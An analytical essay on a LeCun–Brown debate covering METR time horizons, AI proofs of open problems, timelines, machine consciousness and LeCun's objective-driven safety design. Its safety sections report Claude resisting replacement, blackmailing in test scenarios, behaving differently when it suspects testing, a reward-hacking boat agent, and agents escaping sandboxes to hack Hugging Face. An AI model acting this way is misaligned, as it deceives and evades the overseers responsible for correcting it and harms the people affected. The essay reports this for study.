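A small reduction in the penalty can matter a great deal or hardly at all, so it is more useful to look at what the models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks, mostly in software, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released eight days after the debate, had a horizon of about five hours, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she considered this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

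*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added tasks in November 2026 that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, found the same rate at the start of 2026 and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared in METR's measurements by November.

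The measure has weaknesses. METR has to estimate human completion times for most of the longest tasks, and the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Models could therefore pass through that range quickly without improving much. Difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes, where all the progress since the debate has been.

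A more serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate the length of the longest tasks AI could complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports these as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that the real-world horizon at OpenAI grew between June and October, but much more slowly than forecast. His figures are therefore evidence against the steepest forecasts rather than evidence of saturation.

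### Proofs of open problems

Open problems are a stronger test than the Olympiad, because nobody can have leaked their answers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned Ramsey numbers. Any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. With *k* kinds of relationship instead of two, it takes a larger group to guarantee three people who all have the same relationship to one another, and the model proved that the required size grows faster than exponentially in *k*. Timothy Gowers (2026), a Fields medalist, wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he had not necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime. He also rejected the idea that LLMs are good only at finding counterexamples. But he doubted that they surpassed people at every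 part of mathematics, because they are so fast that they would then have produced many more results.

In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, under which waves can be extremely concentrated only for a short time. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Yang (2026), in the Chinese report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, says the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles, which hundreds of papers had relied on. OpenAI had both results checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

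On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Claude's share of the credit is less clear. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

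LeCun's claim that progress was saturating was wrong in mathematics and software. Within a year of the debate, models went from tying with teenage gold medallists to settling questions that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades. The proofs are also strong evidence against the view that LLMs only recombine answers they have read. But a proof can be correct without explaining its result. OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Alpöge's proof came without a paper, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

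### LeCun's remaining defence

LeCun can reply that mathematics and programming are made of symbols, so he would expect LLMs to do well at them. He has not softened his view. Brown University reports that in April 2026 he told an audience that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". In October he and Randall Balestriero published a study. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), they claim that a small model trained on the right data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. If that result holds up, it supports his approach, but it is not evidence about whether LLMs have stopped improving.

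The defence is reasonable for robots, where progress has been slower, but it explains less about where LLMs are weak within language. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks consist entirely of words, but neither has an answer that a computer can check. Whether a task has such an answer seems to predict an LLM's performance better than whether it is symbolic or physical. Still, the best model's evaluations had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Brown himself told his Perimeter audience that computers are weaker at strategy and "taste" than at speed and search.

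Checkable answers matter because they let a program mark a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, a further stage of training. Jackson (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* that Google's Olympiad system was trained this way and was also given a collection of worked solutions and some general hints. Many current systems can also run programs and check their own work. One speaker at the World Science Festival took the use of such tools as a tacit admission that scaling alone had failed. On this view, the systems that proved the theorems are no longer the LLMs that LeCun was criticising.

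LeCun would have trouble relying on this. These systems still write one token at a time, which is what his technical objections are about, and developers were already training them with reinforcement learning when he spoke. Brown's main example that evening was one of these systems. If LeCun meant only models trained to imitate text, he may have been right that they were levelling off, but then his claim did not apply to the products he was calling a dead end.

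The same distinction weakens Brown's argument that predicting text well enough requires understanding what the text is about, though it doesn't weaken his forecast. Much of the later progress in mathematics and programming came from practice in which a checker tested the model's answers. That progress shows what an LLM can learn to do, but not that it would have learned it from prediction alone.

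## Timelines, machine consciousness and safety

LeCun and Brown both expect human-level AI eventually, but no account of the Brooklyn evening reports either man giving a date. LeCun argued that it is further off than the industry believes, citing seventy years of missed deadlines, while Brown extrapolated from the previous five years.

### Earlier predictions of human-level AI

According to Thoughtful Technologist, LeCun said that three generations of researchers had claimed human-level intelligence was close, and that all of them were wrong. The first generation, in the 1950s, had the General Problem Solver and the perceptron. The second, in the 1980s, had expert systems and a revival of neural networks, and the third has LLMs.

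The early optimism was extravagant. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was paying for the perceptron, expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The perceptron was a neural network with one layer of adjustable connections, and it could not even learn to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. The General Problem Solver compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. It could solve puzzles, but larger problems had too many possible sequences of steps for it to search. Expert systems stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. People had to write every rule by hand, and the systems failed on cases the rules did not cover.

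LLMs have none of these faults, since they have many layers and learn from data. They may have another fault that is just as serious, but the history can't show that, so LeCun needs his argument about grounding. The record is also shorter than he suggests, because only two of his three generations have finished. Counting the third as a failure assumes the answer to the question under debate. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After two failures, it gives the next attempt a one in four chance of success. That is a good reason to distrust a confident promise of human-level AI, but it doesn't show that LLMs will fail.

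Neural networks are an awkward example for LeCun from the same history. They were part of both earlier waves, and most researchers lost interest in them after each one. LeCun was among the few who kept working on them, and they now underlie both LLMs and JEPA. The people who predicted quick success in 1958 were wrong about the date, but those who later concluded that the method led nowhere were also mistaken.

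### What each man has said about timing since

LeCun gave his clearest timetable in a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026. He said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. Even his optimistic case therefore puts human-level AI after 2031. He added that the problem was "almost certainly much harder than we think", as it always had been. But he also said there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field*.

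By October LeCun had made an exception for mathematics and software development. Park (2026), in the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, quotes him telling an audience in Seoul that outside those two fields, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. This is a large exception, because developers have trained models hardest in those fields. He then has to explain why the same kind of training could not work elsewhere.

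Brown's forecasts are all conditional. In the abstract of his June talk at the Perimeter Institute, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*, Brown (2026) describes LLMs as having gone from "preschooler to graduate student and beyond" in half a decade, and considers what will happen to physics "if these trends continue". School years are a vivid scale but a poor one for extrapolation, because a graduate student can do everything a preschooler can, whereas an LLM with a graduate student's knowledge of physics lacks a preschooler's physical skills, such as tidying up toys. METR's measurements of task length support Brown's argument better, though they mostly cover software.

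Brown has also described what would persuade him that human intelligence had little left to contribute. According to Antoine Buteau, a writer who has published paraphrases from Brown's interviews, the test is whether an AI given the laws of physics as they stood at the start of the twentieth century can invent general relativity. Models already do well on Brown's graduate exams, but students who pass those exams have already been taught the theory.

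This test and LeCun's dishwasher test measure very different abilities. A machine could reinvent general relativity on a computer and still be unable to clear a table. Brown could then reasonably say that AI had arrived, and LeCun that it had not. Their timelines differ partly because they are waiting for different things.

### Consciousness by 2036

The one date Brown gave in Brooklyn was for conscious AI. According to The Decoder, he said that AI systems could develop consciousness around 2036 if progress continued at its current pace. The subject came up in the closing questions, which Chalmers joined. Chalmers coined the term "the hard problem" for the question of why any physical process comes with experience at all. Science may explain how a brain tells red from green, for example, without explaining why seeing red feels like anything.

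The forecast rests on Brown's view that consciousness results from information processing, whether carbon or silicon does the processing. Chalmers gave one of the best-known arguments for this view. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and at every stage they sincerely report that colours look as bright as ever. Chalmers argues that it would be strange if their experience were fading during this process. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, arguing that simulating a mind on a computer doesn't create a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

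Even if Brown is right about silicon, the predicted date for machine consciousness also assumes that the right kind of processing will appear as models become more capable. No one knows what kind that is, as Brown acknowledged on stage. Thoughtful Technologist reports him saying that current theories of consciousness "all kind of suck" and that people should have "extreme humility" about recognising it. Such humility is a reason not to rule out conscious machines, but it is equally a reason not to predict the year they will arrive. Brown can extrapolate from Olympiad scores or task lengths, but consciousness has no agreed measure to extrapolate from.

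In his 2023 essay *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?*, Chalmers put the chance that the LLMs of the time were conscious at under 10%, and thought it reasonable to give their successors a chance of 25% or more within a decade. He got the second figure by listing what the models seemed to lack, including senses, a body, a memory that feeds back into processing, and a single stable set of goals, then asking how likely developers were to add these things and how likely a system with all of them was to be conscious. This is a better way to forecast consciousness than extending the trend in capability, since a model could become far better at mathematics without gaining anything on the list. Its result is also close to Brown's "could".

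Brown's more practical suggestion was to use AI to study the question. Because researchers can freeze and replay current systems, he called them the first true "model organism for intelligence", comparing them with the fruit flies that biologists breed to study heredity. He hopes that studying intelligence this way will also help explain human consciousness.

An experiment published a few weeks before the event shows how this might work. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as shouting, into a Claude model's network and then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. About 20% of the time, the best model named the concept before the insertion had affected anything it had written. A conversation alone could not have shown this, because LLMs learn from people's descriptions of their inner lives and can imitate those descriptions without having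 an inner life. But the experiment only tests whether a model can detect its own internal states, which even a thermostat with a fault light can do to a small degree. Whether the model experiences anything is still a matter for theory, and Brown thinks the theories are bad.

### LeCun on emotion

LeCun attaches little importance to consciousness. In a 2022 paper on his proposed architecture, he speculated that the brain has a single world model, which it must reconfigure for each new task, and that the feeling of being conscious comes from the part of the brain that reconfigures it. On this account, consciousness is a by-product of having only one world model, and a machine with enough separate models would not need it.

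LeCun is much more willing to talk about emotion. In Brooklyn he defined emotions as the "anticipation of outcomes", according to The Decoder. A system with a world model can predict whether an action will bring it closer to its goal, and LeCun considers that prediction functionally equivalent to an emotion. In this sense, a robot is afraid when it predicts a fall and steps back from the edge. He also expects machines to have a form of morality one day, whose content will depend on the goals and limits people give them.

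The definition is useful to an engineer, but it is too broad. AlphaZero estimates its chance of winning after every move, and nobody supposes that it dreads losing. LeCun could require a richer world model than a chess program has, or he could accept that AlphaZero has a very simple emotion and that how it feels is not a scientific question. The second answer fits his general attitude better, but it sets aside the hard problem, the part of the subject most associated with Chalmers.

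### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's ideas about emotion and safety both come from a design he calls objective-driven AI. The system plans with its world model, as JEPA does, and uses built-in formulas to score each predicted result. One formula measures how far the result is from the goal. The others, the guardrails, add a penalty for anything the designers want to prevent. The system carries out the plan with the lowest total score.

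Suppose a robot has to carry boiling soup to a table. The direct route takes five seconds but passes close to a child, and a detour takes eight. The goal formula adds one penalty point per second, and a guardrail adds 100 points if the robot will come within half a metre of a person. The direct route totals 105 points and the detour 8, so the robot takes the detour. No user can change this by talking to the robot, because the guardrail is part of the calculation that selects every action. LeCun compares such guardrails to the social inhibitions that evolution has built into people.

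An LLM has no such step. Developers train it to make dangerous answers less probable, but an unusual request may still produce one. The Brown Daily Herald reports that LeCun called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" for a similar reason, and said that systems with guardrails would "by construction" not knowingly take actions with dangerous results. Six months later in Seoul, he was more relaxed about LLMs and said developers could fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. The two remarks are compatible only if fine-tuning is good enough for present systems but not for more powerful ones.

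LeCun's promise covers only what the robot does "knowingly." If the world model fails to predict that the child will run across the detour, the guardrail adds no penalty and the robot keeps going. Better world models would reduce this risk but would not fix a badly chosen formula. The robot could leave the soup at the edge of the table, within the child's reach, because neither formula covers what happens after delivery.

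Critics of LeCun's proposal consider this the central unsolved problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for years that people cannot write down everything they care about, and that a capable machine will exploit whatever they leave out. Even a robot with the harmless goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. OpenAI saw a small example of such exploitation in 2016, when it trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game. The program found a lagoon where it could hit the same targets repeatedly, and it beat human players' scores by about 20% without finishing the race. A system that searches more thoroughly for plans that best satisfy its formulas will also be better at finding such loopholes, so LeCun's design makes the choice of formulas more important.

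LeCun's reply is that people have been designing objectives for one another for thousands of years, in the form of laws. He made the comparison in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, which predates the 2024 interview. A law changes how attractive an action is, as a guardrail does, and legislators amend it when someone finds a loophole. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks designing objectives for machines is hopeless. But legislators can leave a great deal out of laws because the people they govern already share most of one another's values and can usually tell what a law is for. Courts and police also deal with people who are no cleverer than they are. Neither condition is guaranteed for the machines that LeCun expects to surpass humans in every domain.

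### Jet engines and deceptive models

LeCun expects engineers to solve such problems the way they made jet engines safe. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise and took decades of fine-tuning. Nobody in 1960 would have sent a thousand people across the Atlantic on an untested jet. In Seoul he said that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

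TIME's editors added a note about the human toll of the trial and error that made flying safe. Aviation could survive its crashes because each was limited to one aircraft and investigators could study the wreckage before engineers designed the next one. LeCun thinks engineers will be able to learn from AI's failures in the same way, because AI will improve gradually in many fields and no superhuman system will appear overnight. His comparison therefore depends on his timeline. If capabilities grow as fast as Brown expects, engineers will have less time to learn from each failure.

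Brown was more worried than LeCun, though he too expects a renaissance, and Pioneer Works introduced him as a "vocal advocate for progress". He said that more powerful technology warrants more concern, and he raised what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with its developers' goals and may deceive people to do so. According to Thoughtful Technologist, he gave examples of Claude resisting replacement, leaving messages for its future self and faking documents.

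These examples seem to come from two Anthropic publications from 2025. The notes and forged documents appear in the May report on Claude Opus 4, for which Apollo Research, an outside tester, examined an early version of the model. In the June study of resistance to replacement, researchers put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm, let them discover that they were about to be replaced, and gave them information they could use for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

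The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened computer fights back. That would count against their having lasting goals of their own, but a blackmail email does the same harm whatever produced it. Another result is more of a problem for LeCun's comparison with jet engines. Claude used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. A jet engine behaves the same way on a test stand whether or not anyone is watching, but if a model can recognise a test, passing it is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

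Brown concluded that developers need to train models carefully so that they reliably obey commands. According to The Decoder, LeCun considered the doomsday scenarios exaggerated.

### The agents of 2026

LeCun said in Brooklyn that LLMs pose no existential threat at present, because danger arises only when systems become autonomous and LLMs cannot plan intelligently. Since then, companies have used LLMs as agents that operate computers for long periods, and METR has found that the best can finish software tasks that take a person about a week.

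In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the attack. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about this and other incidents. LeCun had "zero concerns" about them and blamed poor oversight and system design. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

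This is a different defence from the one he gave in November. Breaking out of a sandbox and into another company's systems takes many steps, each dependent on the one before. LeCun can say that the agents still do not plan in his sense, by predicting the results of their actions with a world model. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance if they can carry out an attack anyway. And if the agents really were doing what people had asked, the incident is an example of Russell's problem, since OpenAI presumably did not want them to attack Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable", but he also told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and the companies he was describing had failed to prevent them.

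He had already raised a concern about safety in his lecture at Brown University, five months after the Brooklyn event. Almost no agents can predict the outcome of their actions, he said, and acting without that ability "might be dangerous". In Brooklyn he had been calm because the models couldn't plan, which is a closely related weakness. He probably has two dangers in mind, since a system that can't foresee consequences may be too limited to take over the world but still able to cause an accident. The Hugging Face attack supports the concern about accidents, but it is not evidence that any present system could escape human control for good.

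LeCun gave Forlini a harsher explanation for other people's fears, saying that many people in AI safety have an agenda, meaning effective altruism, a movement that has devoted much of its attention to risks from AI. He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". This explanation does not account for Brown, whose concern rested on published tests, or for Hinton and Bengio, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winners, who are both deeply worried.

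### Who controls the systems

LeCun's greatest fear is that a few companies will control what people read and hear. He expects AI to mediate every digital interaction soon. He argued that if all the assistants come from a handful of firms on the American west coast or in China, those firms will shape the information that reaches everyone else. He wants open-source systems that people anywhere can adapt to their own languages, values and politics, much as a democracy needs more than one newspaper. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that this concentration of power was "a much bigger danger than everything else", and that people who want to lock AI away for security reasons make it worse.

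The argument does not depend on whether LLMs understand anything, since a superficial assistant can still determine which news its users see. Both men have a commercial interest here. Google keeps its leading Gemini models proprietary, and LeCun told an audience at Brown University that he wanted AMI Labs to become "the main provider of intelligence systems".

Open source is harder to reconcile with LeCun's plan for safety. Objective-driven AI is safe only while its guardrails are in place, and anyone who can download and modify a system can delete the 100-point penalty for approaching a child. A company can prevent this by keeping its system closed, but then it has the control over information that LeCun fears. The law could forbid removing the guardrails, as it forbids disabling a lorry's brakes, but this would be hard to enforce for software that anyone can copy and run in private.
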